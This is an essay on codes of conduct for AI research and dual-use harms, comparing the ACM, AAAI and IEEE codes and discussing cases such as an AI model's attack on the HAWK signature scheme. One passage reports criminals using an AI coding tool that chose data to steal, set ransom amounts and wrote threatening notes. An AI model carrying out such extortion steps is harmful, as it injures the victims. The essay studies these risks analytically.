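# Codes of conduct for AI research and dual-use harms that affect the whole field

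## What codes of conduct are and what dual use means

Codes of conduct for AI research are written statements of how people who study and build artificial intelligence should act. Scientific societies, conferences, research organisations and companies issue them. Some state little more than ideals, such as serving the public good, while others set rules and penalties for breaking them. The codes often address dual use, the possibility that work done for a good purpose may also give others the means to do serious harm. For example, software that helps chemists find medicines could also help a poisoner find toxins.

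Codes of conduct are much older than AI. Rappert's (2004) briefing paper on biological weapons, *Towards a Life Sciences Code*, recounts how codes helped medicine, law and engineering become professions that the public trusted to govern themselves in the nineteenth century. Natural scientists adopted codes later. Their conflicts of interest were less obvious than a doctor's or an engineer's, and some of them believed that science is value-neutral. The American Society for Microbiology published a code of ethics in 1985, partly with biological weapons in mind. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, adopted its own in January 2019, adapting one from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

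### Codes, laws, contracts and standards

Broadly, a code of conduct is an organization's written statement of how the people it addresses should act. It may be aspirational, advisory or enforceable. In *Ethics Codes*, Sampford and Breakey define professional codes more narrowly, as official and public documents. The broad definition suits AI better because a company's internal rules can govern its researchers' daily work without being public.

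The phrase "code of conduct" has recently gained another use. In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft "code of conduct" for AI models, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The draft is meant to guide how the company develops models from 2027 on, so that people keep control of them. Such a document is closer to a product specification than to a code for researchers.

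Laws and codes of conduct differ in whom they bind. A society's code binds its members, and a conference's code binds people who attend or submit work. The European Union's 2021 export regulation applies to anyone who sends certain sensitive goods or software out of the Union. According to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, that includes an individual researcher who transmits the software electronically. Such a researcher needs an authorisation even if they have never joined a society or signed anything.

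Codes and laws can still overlap, and Rappert warns that a code that only repeats legislation risks being redundant. He sees more room for codes where legislators struggle to write a rule. His examples include two experiments from around 2001, one in which a team inserted an immune-system gene into the mousepox virus and another in which a team built poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In such cases, the research was otherwise acceptable, but its findings and techniques caused concern. Laboratory containment rules do little about those, so somebody has to judge whether to do the work and how to report it.

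An employee's duties under an employment contract are owed to the employer, and a code from outside the firm can conflict with them. Under principle 2.3 of the AAAI code, professionals must follow both the law and their organisation's policies "unless there is a compelling ethical justification to do otherwise". They should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it, and they must accept responsibility if they do break it. AAAI offers them no protection from dismissal. Members of the Australian Society for Microbiology, however, undertake to support colleagues who get into difficulties by following its code.

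In *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, Gosier (2026) interviewed Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University who proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession, with an oath and an association that sets standards, investigates complaints and disciplines members. An engineer could then refuse a manager's order on the grounds that it violates professional standards, without having to resign. The engineer's leverage would presumably come from the licence, because an employer who may hire only licensed engineers could not replace the one who refuses with someone from outside the profession. Sharma concedes that this would take time, because professions grow out of people meeting and sharing knowledge.

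Technical standards are easier to tell apart from codes because they cover products or processes. A standard might set how thick the wall of a pressure vessel must be, while an engineer's code deals with whether she may sign off a vessel she has not inspected.

### From oaths to terms of employment

Codes vary a good deal in how strictly they bind people. Oaths and pledges are among the least binding, since they depend on the conscience of the person who takes them. Student Pugwash, an American student group, wrote a pledge in the 1990s in which young scientists promise to "consider the ethical implications" of their work.

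Rappert sorts codes into three kinds. Aspirational codes set out ideals, advisory codes add guidance on how to act, and enforceable codes are part of a system of professional or legal regulation that can punish a breach. He notes that people often call the first kind "codes of ethics", the second "codes of conduct" and the third "codes of practice". But usage is loose, and Rappert (2007) describes "code of conduct" as an umbrella phrase for all sorts of code, so a document's title is a poor guide to what it does.

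When a code states an ideal, people who disagree can both claim to follow it. The American microbiologists' code of 1985 obliged members to discourage uses of their science "contrary to the welfare of humankind", but members had argued for years over whether research on biological weapons served that welfare. In 1970 their society's president had defended such research because it could help to prevent disease, and nothing in the 1985 wording contradicts his argument.

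Many codes combine goals meant to inspire with rules meant to be enforced. The Academy of Management (AOM), a society of business scholars, explains that its code contains both goals it calls unenforceable and standards it enforces. The AAAI code is also meant partly to inspire and partly to serve as a basis for discipline. Codes that companies write into their terms of employment are among the most binding, because an employee who breaches one can lose their job.

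The effect of a penalty depends on what the body imposing it controls. The University of Oxford's *Professional codes of ethics*, a 2016 project page, describes several means of enforcement: professional bodies can restrict membership, funders can make ethical conduct a condition of a grant, and the worst cases can lead to legal action. In some professions, a person who loses membership can no longer practise. The page adds that AI researchers may have no link to any accredited professional body. Sharma's proposal for a licence shows that ten years later the field still has no general equivalent of membership required to practise, so a researcher expelled from AAAI can continue training models.

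No single organization issues the authoritative code for AI, either. AAAI and ACM write codes for their members and hope the whole profession will follow them. Their conferences have separate codes. Public bodies issue codes too, such as the Danish Agency for Higher Education and Science's *Danish Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2026), which replaced a 2014 edition partly to take account of AI. The US National Academy of Medicine has written an AI code for health and medicine, which NCI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Code of Conduct Offers Guide for Cancer Researchers* recommends. Companies add rules for their own staff. A researcher can easily be subject to four or five of these at once, and nobody is responsible for making them consistent.

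### Three senses of dual use

Most professional codes assume, as the Oxford page makes explicit, that professionals control their product and can ensure that people use it well. An engineer who follows good practice, for example, can expect the bridge to stand. Dual use makes this assumption less reliable, because the harm comes from someone else's use of the work, often long after it is finished. People disagree about what counts as dual use, and three definitions matter for AI.

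The oldest definition of dual use contrasts civil with military use. EU export law defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that have both kinds of use. The European Parliament's *List of dual-use items* (2021) also includes items that may contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In practice, officials work largely from a list that ranges from nuclear materials to computers and lasers. The European Commission last updated it in November 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. Exporters can look up an item on the list, but it is less useful to a scientist wondering about an idea that nobody has listed yet.

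Biologists came to define dual use by the potential for misuse rather than by military use. The National Science Advisory Board on Biosecurity, which advises the US government, treats research as dual use if it can serve both benevolent and malevolent purposes, but concedes that virtually all life sciences research might qualify. In 2007 the board therefore proposed a narrower category, "dual use research of concern". It covers research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others "could directly" misapply to threaten public health and safety, crops, animals, the environment or materiel. The words "directly" and "reasonably" limit the category to research that contributes more than remotely to a threat and whose misuse scientists could have foreseen. The board also named seven kinds of result that might meet the test,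 including making a pathogen spread more easily, disrupting immunity and reconstituting an extinct agent.

In the summer of 2026 the White House tied federal research funding to a similar list. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the new US policy seems to cover all pathogens and bars federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. Several resemble the board's categories, but the ban on "mirror life", microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, has no direct counterpart there. Scientists who break the rules can lose their federal funding and face a five-year bar on new life-science grants. Even some supporters of tighter control fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The board meant its criterion to help scientists reflect on their own work,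 where slightly loose wording does little harm. Under a funding ban, it puts the funding of every borderline project at risk. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The third definition comes from language technology, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) objected that the civil–military definition fits only some projects in their field, and they wrote their own after surveying researchers. They define dual use as the malicious reuse of research artefacts, such as code, data and models, whose makers had no harmful intent. The definition excludes artefacts made to do harm and those whose main use is harmful anyway, a group in which they include tools for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. It also excludes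 harm that nobody intended.

A hypothetical case shows the differences. Suppose a university group releases a translation model to help clinics talk with refugees whose language commercial systems handle badly. An army uses it to translate intercepted radio traffic. A security service uses it to identify dissidents among the refugees. In the clinics, the model repeatedly refers to female doctors as men.

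The army's use makes the model dual use under the civil–military definition, though whether its makers need an export licence depends on the list and the destination. The hunt for dissidents is harder to classify, because EU law requires authorisation for exports of cybersurveillance items likely to be used for internal repression, but a general translation model may not be such an item. The life-science criterion probably covers none of the three uses, since the board was concerned with threats such as engineered pathogens. Under the definition from *Thorny Roses*, the hunt for dissidents looks like the central case. The wrongly gendered doctors do not count, because Kaffee and colleagues expressly exclude gender bias in machine translation as an unintended harm.

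Kaffee and colleagues separate "violence", which is harm done without permission, from "sanction", which those in power regard as justified, and they focus their definition of dual use on violence. A security service acting under a statute would say that it was imposing sanctions, so the definition is weakest on government surveillance, a frequent worry among their own respondents.

For AI research in general, a simpler definition is that research, knowledge or tools are dual-use if they serve a beneficial purpose and people can also use them to cause serious harm. This keeps the breadth of the biologists' first definition and does not require proof of malice. The army's use and the security service's can both count, depending on how grave the results are. The mistranslation in the doctors' case is still a defect, which other parts of a code may cover. The definition depends heavily on the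 word "serious", which is open to argument, but without some threshold nearly every useful tool would qualify.

### Four counts on which a code can be limited

The scope of a code is what it reaches, and an issuer can limit it on four counts.

- People: AAAI can suspend or expel its own members and nobody else.
- Activities: ACM's *Code of Conduct* for the CI 2026 conference covers how participants treat one another, and leaves aside what their papers might make possible.
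- Harms: item 12 of the Australian Society for Microbiology's code is about biological warfare agents only.
- Consequences of a breach: a member of the Academy of Management who ignores its unenforceable goals faces no penalty for it.

A general code addresses a whole profession or research organisation and all its work, as the AAAI code does. A narrow code is limited to one activity, one issue or one employer. HCSS's *Think First, Prompt Second*, from a Dutch research institute, covers only the use of generative AI in research work. The Hague Ethical Guidelines, which a group of chemists wrote in 2015 to support the ban on chemical weapons, centre on one family of harms. A code can also be broad in one respect and narrow in another. The Institution of Civil Engineers applies its code to every member, whatever their grade, role or location, but not to non-members (ICE, 2026).

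A code limited to one harm can still be unclear about what it covers. The Australian item forbids members "to engage knowingly in research for the production or promotion" of biological warfare agents. Rappert points out that it mentions research but not development, and that it leaves open whether work on defences counts. If it does, the item conflicts with another in the same code, under which members must help protect the community from microbiological hazards. He gives the example of a US Defense Intelligence Agency plan, reported by the *New York Times* in September 2001, to make a more potent anthrax bacterium, officially to test a vaccine. Rappert argues that if the Australian code had applied in the United States, both supporters and opponents of the plan could have quoted it.

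## Harms that belong to a whole field, and the argument that narrow codes miss them

Unlike the Australian microbiologists, AI researchers often can't name the harm they want to prevent, because one piece of work may contribute a little to many harms without being the main cause of any. Cross-cutting harms are dual-use harms that arise from a field's shared methods, combined output or organisation rather than from one paper or application. The case for a broad code of conduct in AI depends largely on these harms.

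Harms to a whole field overlap only partly with the usual categories of AI risk. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse happens when someone deliberately uses a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find undesirable. Accidents happen when the intended use has harmful side effects. Structural risks come from AI's wider effects on society, such as unrest after mass job losses. The paper also separates general-purpose models from specialised ones, known risks from speculative ones, and political, cyber and physical effects from one another.

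These categories mostly describe how harm happens, while "cross-cutting" describes where in research it begins. If a gang uses a general-purpose coding model to extort money, the harm falls under misuse. It is also cross-cutting, because the model's ability came from methods that serve all programming. "Human enfeeblement", in which people rely on AI until they lose skills and judgement, would also come from the field as a whole. But it can happen without anyone misusing AI, so it is not a dual-use harm, and the argument for broader codes does not depend on it.

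### Where cross-cutting harms come from

Some of these harms begin with general methods. A better way of training neural networks, the statistical models behind most current AI, can improve translation, tumour detection and malware. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, argues that attempts to restrict such foundational research are misguided. He considers limits reasonable only for very specific applied work, such as research on synthetic media, and even those limits trouble him because they undermine scientific freedom.

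Hagendorff uses "forbidden knowledge" to mean knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. He is concerned with knowledge that is dangerous because of what could happen if it were made public. He suggests judging a finding by how much harm it could do and how soon, how easily people could obtain it, how much skill they would need, and how readily others would notice its misuse. Researchers can then decide how much to release, from a bare idea through pseudocode and trained models to a finished product. The makers of Pluribus, a program that beats professional poker players, published only pseudocode because they thought releasing the full code would do online poker more harm than good.

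This kind of assessment suits a finding that is dangerous by itself. It works less well for what Hagendorff calls "the dynamics of many small inventions". His example is deepfakes. Suppose twenty groups each make synthetic faces slightly sharper or lip movements slightly better timed. Each group could assess its own paper honestly and find little to worry about, since the paper adds hardly anything to what a forger can already do. Together, though, the twenty papers enable the forger to make a convincing video of a politician.

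A researcher in one of those groups may also reason that somebody else would publish the same improvement anyway. Hagendorff answers that restraint spreads by imitation, and that others might not do the work. The second point is correct, but it matters little when the improvement is small and many teams are close to it. His evidence for imitation is thin, since two of the three studies he cites are about solar panels and diets. But if one group's restraint achieves little, researchers have a reason to want rules that many groups adopt at once.

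Other work never reaches a journal or conference. Hagendorff notes that companies have no established academic publication process, so editors have no chance to object to their findings. Academics can also avoid editors by posting papers on preprint servers. He cites a report on mathematicians who were asked what they would do with a fast factoring algorithm that broke common encryption. They typically said they would post it online immediately.

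Cross-cutting harms can also come from combining AI with another science. Even experts find this danger hard to judge, because each group knows only part of the problem. Boulanin and colleagues report that AI researchers tend to be very worried that models will make biological weapons easier to design and obtain. Biosecurity specialists more often reply that an attacker also needs intent, skill and money, and that states that tried to make such weapons in the past found it difficult and expensive. Combining fields also makes it unclear whose code should apply. A chemists' society has no authority over the programmers who build a molecule generator, and those programmers may think poisons are the chemists' responsibility.

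### Three test cases

Codes are easier to compare when they face the same cases. The three below differ in where the harm begins.

In the first, hypothetical case, a university group invents a training method that makes language models better at long software tasks. Models trained this way can follow a plan for hours, test their own code and recover from mistakes. Although the group never trains them on security problems, they also become better at finding flaws in software, which helps both the people who repair the flaws and the people who exploit them.

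Something close to this has already happened with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company did not train it on security tasks, and its skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic (2026) thought these abilities could "reshape cybersecurity" and set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers early access so that they could repair their software first. A university group that publishes a method has no comparable control over who uses it.

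The second case is from 2022, when researchers published an experiment in which they used generative AI meant for drug discovery to design new toxic molecules. Boulanin and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI might introduce new ways of doing harm. Somebody would still have to make the substances, and any danger came from combining an AI method with knowledge about toxicity.

In the third case, a company had an ability before outsiders knew of it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that an international team designed HAWK to stay secure against future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for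 a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK relies on. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. It reduced the expected computation needed to recover a key in the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and no working system used HAWK. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised it on managing the project.

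Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to partners in government and industry, and published the attack when it notified the standards body's public mailing list. Outsiders could not have run the same search. Anthropic's April risk report describes the model as heavily used inside the company but available only to certain customers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, calls it "(still) unreleased" in late July.

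This case would be harder if the attack worked on a cipher that people use every day. Anthropic raises this possibility and asks how researchers should react. It believes the answer will need input from academia, government and industry. Until they agree on one, whoever finds such a flaw has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait, and who may keep using the model in the meantime.

### The argument in four premises

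The argument that narrow codes miss cross-cutting harms, and that AI therefore needs a general one, has four premises.

1. Cross-cutting harms exist.
2. A code gives no duty outside its scope.
3. Today's narrow codes, taken together, leave these harms uncovered.
4. A general code would do better than law or further narrow codes.

One real case is enough to establish the first premise, and Boulanin and colleagues describe one. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that criminals had used Claude's coding tool for theft and extortion. The tool had chosen which data to steal, set ransom amounts and written threatening notes. The criminals relied on the tool's general skill at programming and writing, so they didn't need a paper on extortion.

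The likely extent of this kind of harm is much less certain. Boulanin and colleagues asked a small group of internationally recognised experts to rate their concern about misuse of AI from 0 to 5. Fourteen of fifteen gave the top rating to political uses such as deception and surveillance, nine of fifteen to cyberattacks, and only one of fourteen to physical attacks. These ratings don't measure how much misuse comes from the field's shared methods rather than from particular products. The experts disagreed more about accidents and structural risks, including how likely they were.

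The second premise is true almost by definition, but a researcher whose work falls outside a code still has moral and legal duties. The code adds no duty of its own, so colleagues cannot appeal to it and its issuer cannot enforce it. Explicitly excluding a kind of work may do more damage than not mentioning it, because authors can take the exclusion as permission.

The 2022 paper checklist of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS shows how this can happen. Researchers who improved the quality of generative models might point out that others could use them to make deepfakes. But researchers who developed a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks did "not need to mention" that it could help people train deepfake models faster. The inventors of the hypothetical training method could reasonably conclude that they were in the second group, although the checklist also warned that foundational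 research can have societal impacts.

Authors still differ in how they answer the conference's question about impacts. *PotARCin* (2026), which tests models on abstract reasoning, answers "N/A" because its authors expect no large societal impact. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a paper on AI-written programs for abstract puzzles, discusses the dual-use risks of stronger code generation. Both answers may be right, since measuring an ability is different from improving it, but the authors had to work out for themselves how far their responsibility went.

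The third premise needs the most evidence, because a gap in one code proves little if another code fills it. The current NeurIPS ethics code (2026) covers a fairly broad range of harms. Under it, contributors should consider how their technology could foreseeably injure or kill people, including through misuse, and should release high-risk models with safeguards. Its main limit is that it applies only to research submitted to the conference, so it would give Anthropic's researchers no duty over a cipher attack that they never submitted. But the code also notes that funders and research institutions may impose their own codes, and German research organisations likewise work with several layers of rules.

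Company codes might cover the attack that was never submitted. But the political philosopher interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022) thinks these codes achieve little unless they become norms for the whole profession. Boulanin and colleagues found that civil-society guidance for AI practitioners rarely links their work to international peace and security, except on issues such as weapons. This makes it more likely that narrow codes miss field-wide harms, but only a comparison of the codes' wording can establish that they do.

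The fourth premise is the most ambitious, because it compares a general code with two alternatives. One is to write more narrow codes, but somebody must notice a gap before writing a code to fill it, and a field that produces general methods will keep creating new gaps. A code for AI in chemistry would have been useful in 2022, but it would not have covered ciphers.

Law is a more serious alternative to codes, because it binds people whether or not they have joined anything. But Hagendorff argues that export controls are hard to enforce, since people can copy software at almost no cost and send it abroad with few traces, and that laws written too early may stifle useful work. He also places codes among the less stringent measures and warns that they can have a "figleaf function", deflecting criticism without changing much. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that self-governance will not be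 sufficient, because managing AI risk is a collective action problem. A careful company bears costs that its rivals can avoid, so governments have to set minimum standards for all.

A general code could still be worth having if it did something that laws and narrow codes do not, such as requiring researchers to consider misuse in situations that no legislator has foreseen. This claim is weaker than the fourth premise and easier to defend. It would support a general code alongside legislation, but not in place of it.

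### Vague duties and rules that date

Even if all four premises hold, a general code has to be definite enough to guide people. Under principle 1.1 of the AAAI code, AI professionals should use their skills for human well-being, "both individually and collectively". People on opposite sides could both cite this principle, as with the American microbiologists' code of 1985. The inventors of the training method could argue that better models will repair a lot of software, and their critics could argue that the same models will help attackers. The word "collectively" comes close to addressing the problem of many small papers, but it doesn't give a researcher writing one of them any guidance.

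The National Science Advisory Board on Biosecurity faced the same difficulty when it prepared a tool kit for scientists who wanted to write codes. It advised them to base how general a code was on what they wanted it to achieve. The board thought a code was best used to educate scientists and raise their awareness (NIH, 2013). A general duty can serve that purpose if it makes researchers consider how others might use their work. But it is a poor basis for expelling anyone, because the accused can always argue that the duty means something else.

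The board also showed how to make a general duty more concrete. Its basic principle is that everyone involved in any stage of life sciences research must avoid or minimise the harm that could come from malevolent use. Under this principle, it listed five responsibilities for scientists, which are to assess their own research for dual-use potential, keep up with the relevant literature and rules, train others, act as role models, and stay alert to misuse. Duties about procedure like these are easier to enforce than duties about outcomes, because people can easily check whether anyone assessed the training method, even though they may disagree about what the assessment should conclude.

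Specific rules also go out of date. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four stages over nine months, partly because it feared cheaper disinformation campaigns. Hagendorff treated the model as a leading example of sensitive research. A rule written then for text generators as capable as GPT-2 would now apply to practically every language model in use, so it would no longer single out the dangerous ones. Capabilities changed even faster in cryptography. Anthropic writes that within a year language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

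The board responded by treating a code as a "living document" that its authors re-examine periodically. This takes time, as the board admitted, and a professional society may need a members' vote for every change. The society could reduce this burden by keeping its principles in the code and its examples in an annex that a committee can update. A rule that researchers should warn those who can repair a flaw before publishing it will also probably need changing less often than a rule about models above a certain size.

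Making a code more general or revising it does not fully remove the trade-off between narrow and broad codes. Kaffee and colleagues cite the bioethicist David Resnik's argument that people overlook real risks if the definition of dual use is too narrow, and that the task of reducing risk becomes unmanageable if it is too broad. The same applies to the duties a code imposes. If a code required every AI researcher to examine every possible misuse, many would soon copy standard paragraphs to comply.

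### Whether to regulate research at all

A different objection is that nobody can sort general-purpose research into safe and dangerous work beforehand. Kaffee and colleagues summarise Marchant and Pope's 2009 case against forbidding areas of science. Scientists cannot predict which advances will have harmful applications, and legislators cannot define them precisely while a field is changing. Bans are also hard to enforce across borders, go out of date, and may serve parochial interests.

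In the 2022 survey by Kaffee and colleagues, which drew 48 complete responses, about 23% of answers on preventing misuse described choosing tasks that seemed unlikely to be misused. One respondent favoured "niche tasks which (hopefully) can't be generalised such that they become harmful". That may work for a tool with a single use, but it doesn't help people who develop general methods, because generalising is the purpose of their work. Almost a third of the answers described no preventive steps.

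However, a code can have researchers reassess possible harms as the work develops, so it does not have to rely on prediction. Respondents to the survey mostly considered misuse while planning a project and writing it up, and less often after submitting the paper. Kaffee and colleagues point out that harms are often clearer once the code, data or model exists. The inventors of the training method could not list all its uses at the start, but before releasing it they could test whether models trained with it had become better at breaking into systems. A small group may lack the money or expertise for such a test, and then a duty to run one would have little effect unless a university or funder helped.

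Boulanin and colleagues favour a similar approach, which they call responsible innovation. Developers identify the risks and benefits of their work, estimate how large and how likely they are, and adjust the work accordingly. Since the procedure does not depend on a particular technology or kind of risk, the authors think it can deal with misuse, accidents and structural risks alike. They add that it is no cure-all, and people who look for only one kind of risk can still miss the others.

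Some critics would go further and leave research alone, because they think society should restrict misuse instead. Carmakers are not usually to blame for what criminals do with cars. Boulanin and colleagues note that Toyota's pick-up trucks became ISIS's favourite vehicles, but few people would want a code of conduct for engine research as a result. The objection is particularly strong in cryptography. Cryptographers learn to trust a cipher by trying to break it, and the attack on HAWK exposed a weakness before anyone depended on the scheme. A code that discouraged such attacks would have left the flaw for someone else to find.

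Boulanin and colleagues reply that AI differs from trucks in degree. It lets people with little skill do things that once required experts and operate at a much larger scale, and it may make new kinds of harm possible. The difference is real, but its size depends on the application, as the dispute over biological weapons shows. They also point out that a manufacturer can do little once its product is in circulation. The drone maker DJI has publicly opposed any use of its products as weapons, yet armies have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine.

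Most of the duties discussed above require researchers only to assess, warn or delay, so the objection is also wrong to assume that a code must restrict research. Hagendorff wants to limit how scientists share their findings, not which legitimate questions they pursue. In computer security, researchers commonly hold back the details of a flaw until the system's owner has had time to repair it. Hagendorff doubts that this can work for all dangerous findings in machine learning, because some have no patch. For example, a software fix can't remove a forger's knowledge of how to make convincing videos.

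Penalties for misuse also come late when a flaw affects many people at once. If a model broke a cipher that people use every day, the police could pursue whoever exploited the flaw, but they could not make intercepted messages secret again. Protecting people would depend mostly on the few researchers who knew about the flaw before it was exploited.

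## The general codes of the computing societies

Researchers who know about such a flaw may already have a general code to follow if they belong to one of the big computing societies. ACM is open to computing professionals of every kind, AAAI specialises in AI, and many members of IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, work on machine learning or robotics. Their codes cover a member's professional work on any topic and for any employer. If a broad code is the remedy for cross-cutting harms, these three codes are the obvious place to look.

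All three codes are older than the AI models that now raise the problem. ACM (2018) adopted its code in June 2018 to replace one from 1992. AAAI adopted nearly the same text seven months later, changing little beyond "computing professional" to "AI professional", and its published history of the code lists nothing after that. Idaho State University, which recommends the IEEE code to students, dates that code's wording to June 2020. ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics is responsible for recommending updates. In October 2025, its list of recent activities included conference papers on using the code, but no revision.

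### Misuse by others in the ACM and AAAI codes

The two codes share their numbering, so principle 1.2 is the same rule in both. Under principle 1.1, professionals should consider whether the results of their efforts "will be used in socially ...". This is probably the provision that covers dual use most broadly, because "results" can include a paper or a training method and the users can be strangers, but it only requires professionals to consider the question.

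Principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. When harm is an intentional part of a system, those responsible must make sure it is ethically justified. When it is unintended, they must undo or mitigate it as far as possible. In both cases, they should minimise it.

Misuse fits awkwardly into the division between intended and unintended harm. If a poisoner uses a drug-discovery model, the poisoner intends the harm but the model's makers do not, so the makers' duty is to undo or mitigate it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block the user or withdraw the model, but a university group that has published its method can't take it back. That leaves the group with the principle's milder advice, to consider potential impacts carefully beforehand and to follow "generally accepted best practices". In AI there is little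 agreement on good practice for general methods that might be misused.

The same principle obliges professionals to report signs of risk in a system. If their leaders do nothing, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'", although they should assess the situation first, because careless reports can do harm too. Principle 1.7 makes reporting harder by requiring professionals to protect trade secrets, research data and unpublished papers, except where the information is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code. Even then, they may disclose it only to "appropriate authorities", a term neither society defines.

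Suppose a company's researcher learns that an unreleased model can break a widely used cipher, and the company keeps this secret while it continues to use the model. The company may have broken no law and none of its own rules. To justify reporting this outside the company, the researcher would have to argue that the secrecy breaches the code itself. That argument is reasonable because under principle 2.5 professionals "must" report to the appropriate parties anything that might result in major risk, and the word "must" is rare in these codes. But the researcher would be risking their career on an interpretation that neither society has confirmed.

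Principle 2.5 also covers systems whose future risks nobody can reliably predict. Professionals should reassess such a system frequently as it evolves in use, or not deploy it. This sensibly answers the objection that scientists can't foresee how others will use general-purpose work, because it requires repeated checks rather than a forecast. Read literally, this provision would apply to every large language model on the market, but not obviously to a paper, because publishing a training method is not deploying a system.

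The ACM code's strongest sentence on misuse comes at the end of principle 2.9. Where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) quotes Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the task force that wrote the code, on whether programmers should facilitate things that are bad for society: "No, I should not." The code's sentence is more cautious. Some misuse of almost any general tool is predictable, so a strict reading would rule out web browsers, while a loose one would rule out nothing. Principle 2.9 is also about computer security, and it concerns attackers who tamper with a system more than customers who use a working system for bad ends.

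Principle 3.7 comes closest to a duty for the field as a whole. Leaders whose systems become part of the infrastructure of society should monitor how society uses them, and the codes define a leader loosely enough to include a professor with doctoral students. Where no appropriate standards of care exist, professionals "have a duty to ensure they are developed". This makes them responsible for a gap in the rules, while nearly all the other principles concern a professional's own work. However, the duty begins only when a system is already part of commerce, health care or government, and a new method may cause harm well before that.

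### The shorter IEEE code

IEEE members agree to ten short undertakings on professional conduct, fair treatment and support for colleagues, without the explanatory guidance that ACM supplies. The most relevant undertaking is to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount and "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". Members also agree to improve public understanding of what new technologies, including "intelligent systems", can do and how they may affect society. A separate promise not to injure others covers only a member's own false or malicious actions.

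IEEE's disclosure duty is firmer than anything in ACM's principle 1.1, but it suits conventional engineering better than dual-use research. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge protects people by announcing it, whereas a researcher who finds that a molecule generator can design nerve agents may endanger people by announcing it in detail. IEEE does not specify who should receive the disclosure or how complete it should be, so the duty could support either a private warning to the authorities or a public demonstration.

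### Words the codes leave out

None of the three codes contains the phrase "dual use" or mentions weapons. The ACM and AAAI codes use the word "misuse" only in principle 2.9. They mention research twice in passing, in a list of confidential material and in principle 3.1's list of tasks during which professionals should keep the public good in mind. The IEEE code does not mention research.

ACM's task force kept such lists short and named no particular technologies because it wanted wording that would apply to new ones as they emerged, its members explained in *ACM Code of Ethics* in Communications of the ACM. That is a good reason for not naming neural networks, but it doesn't explain omitting dual use, which is not a technology and was an old problem by 2018. The task force also preferred "should" to "must", because principles can conflict and a professional who "must" follow both would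 break the code whatever they did. In the third draft, "should" appeared 76 times and "must" three times.

The societies' codes state no explicit duty to consider misuse, but they exempt nobody. The 2022 NeurIPS checklist, by contrast, listed things that papers on generic algorithms did not need to mention. A conscientious researcher can derive a duty to consider misuse from principles 1.1, 1.2, 2.5 and 2.9, but the codes give no threshold for how serious a danger must be, no procedure for assessing it and no advice on withholding part of a result. A less conscientious colleague can read the same principles as rules for people who build products.

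One of the fictional cases that ACM published with its code shows how much difference a specific clause makes. A medical researcher called Quinn builds a tool that links anonymous genetic records, clinical diagnoses and social media posts. Quinn finds a bug and suggests releasing the source code so that others can check it. In its analysis, ACM advises against this because outsiders could use the tool to identify people in the data. ACM recommends consulting the ethics review board again and perhaps sharing the code only on request, under restricted terms.

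This is a dual-use case, though ACM does not call it one. ACM could give definite advice because principle 1.6 sets out detailed duties on privacy, including a warning about merging data collections. No principle sets out comparably detailed duties for toxic molecules or software exploits. The case also gives a reason for caution about leaving such decisions to review boards. ACM notes that the board might lack the technical expertise to see that releasing the code was "tantamount to releasing the merged data".

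### The argument over weapons

The silence on weapons, by contrast, was deliberate. Some members had complained that "Avoid harm" was inconsistent with military and police work, where some systems are meant partly to cause harm. The task force responded in its third draft by adding the sentence about harm that is an intentional part of a system. In a footnote to the annotated version, ACM (2017) explained that the sentence was meant to show that people could work in the defence industry without breaching the code.

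Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, criticised the change. The draft required professionals to minimise unintended harm but not intended harm. Becker imagined a team choosing between a bomb that disables electronics and a hydrogen bomb, and argued that the draft would favour the hydrogen bomb because so much of its harm is intended. The final code requires professionals to minimise all harm, so the example no longer applies. Becker had made the criticism publicly that June, but could not say whether it had led to the new wording.

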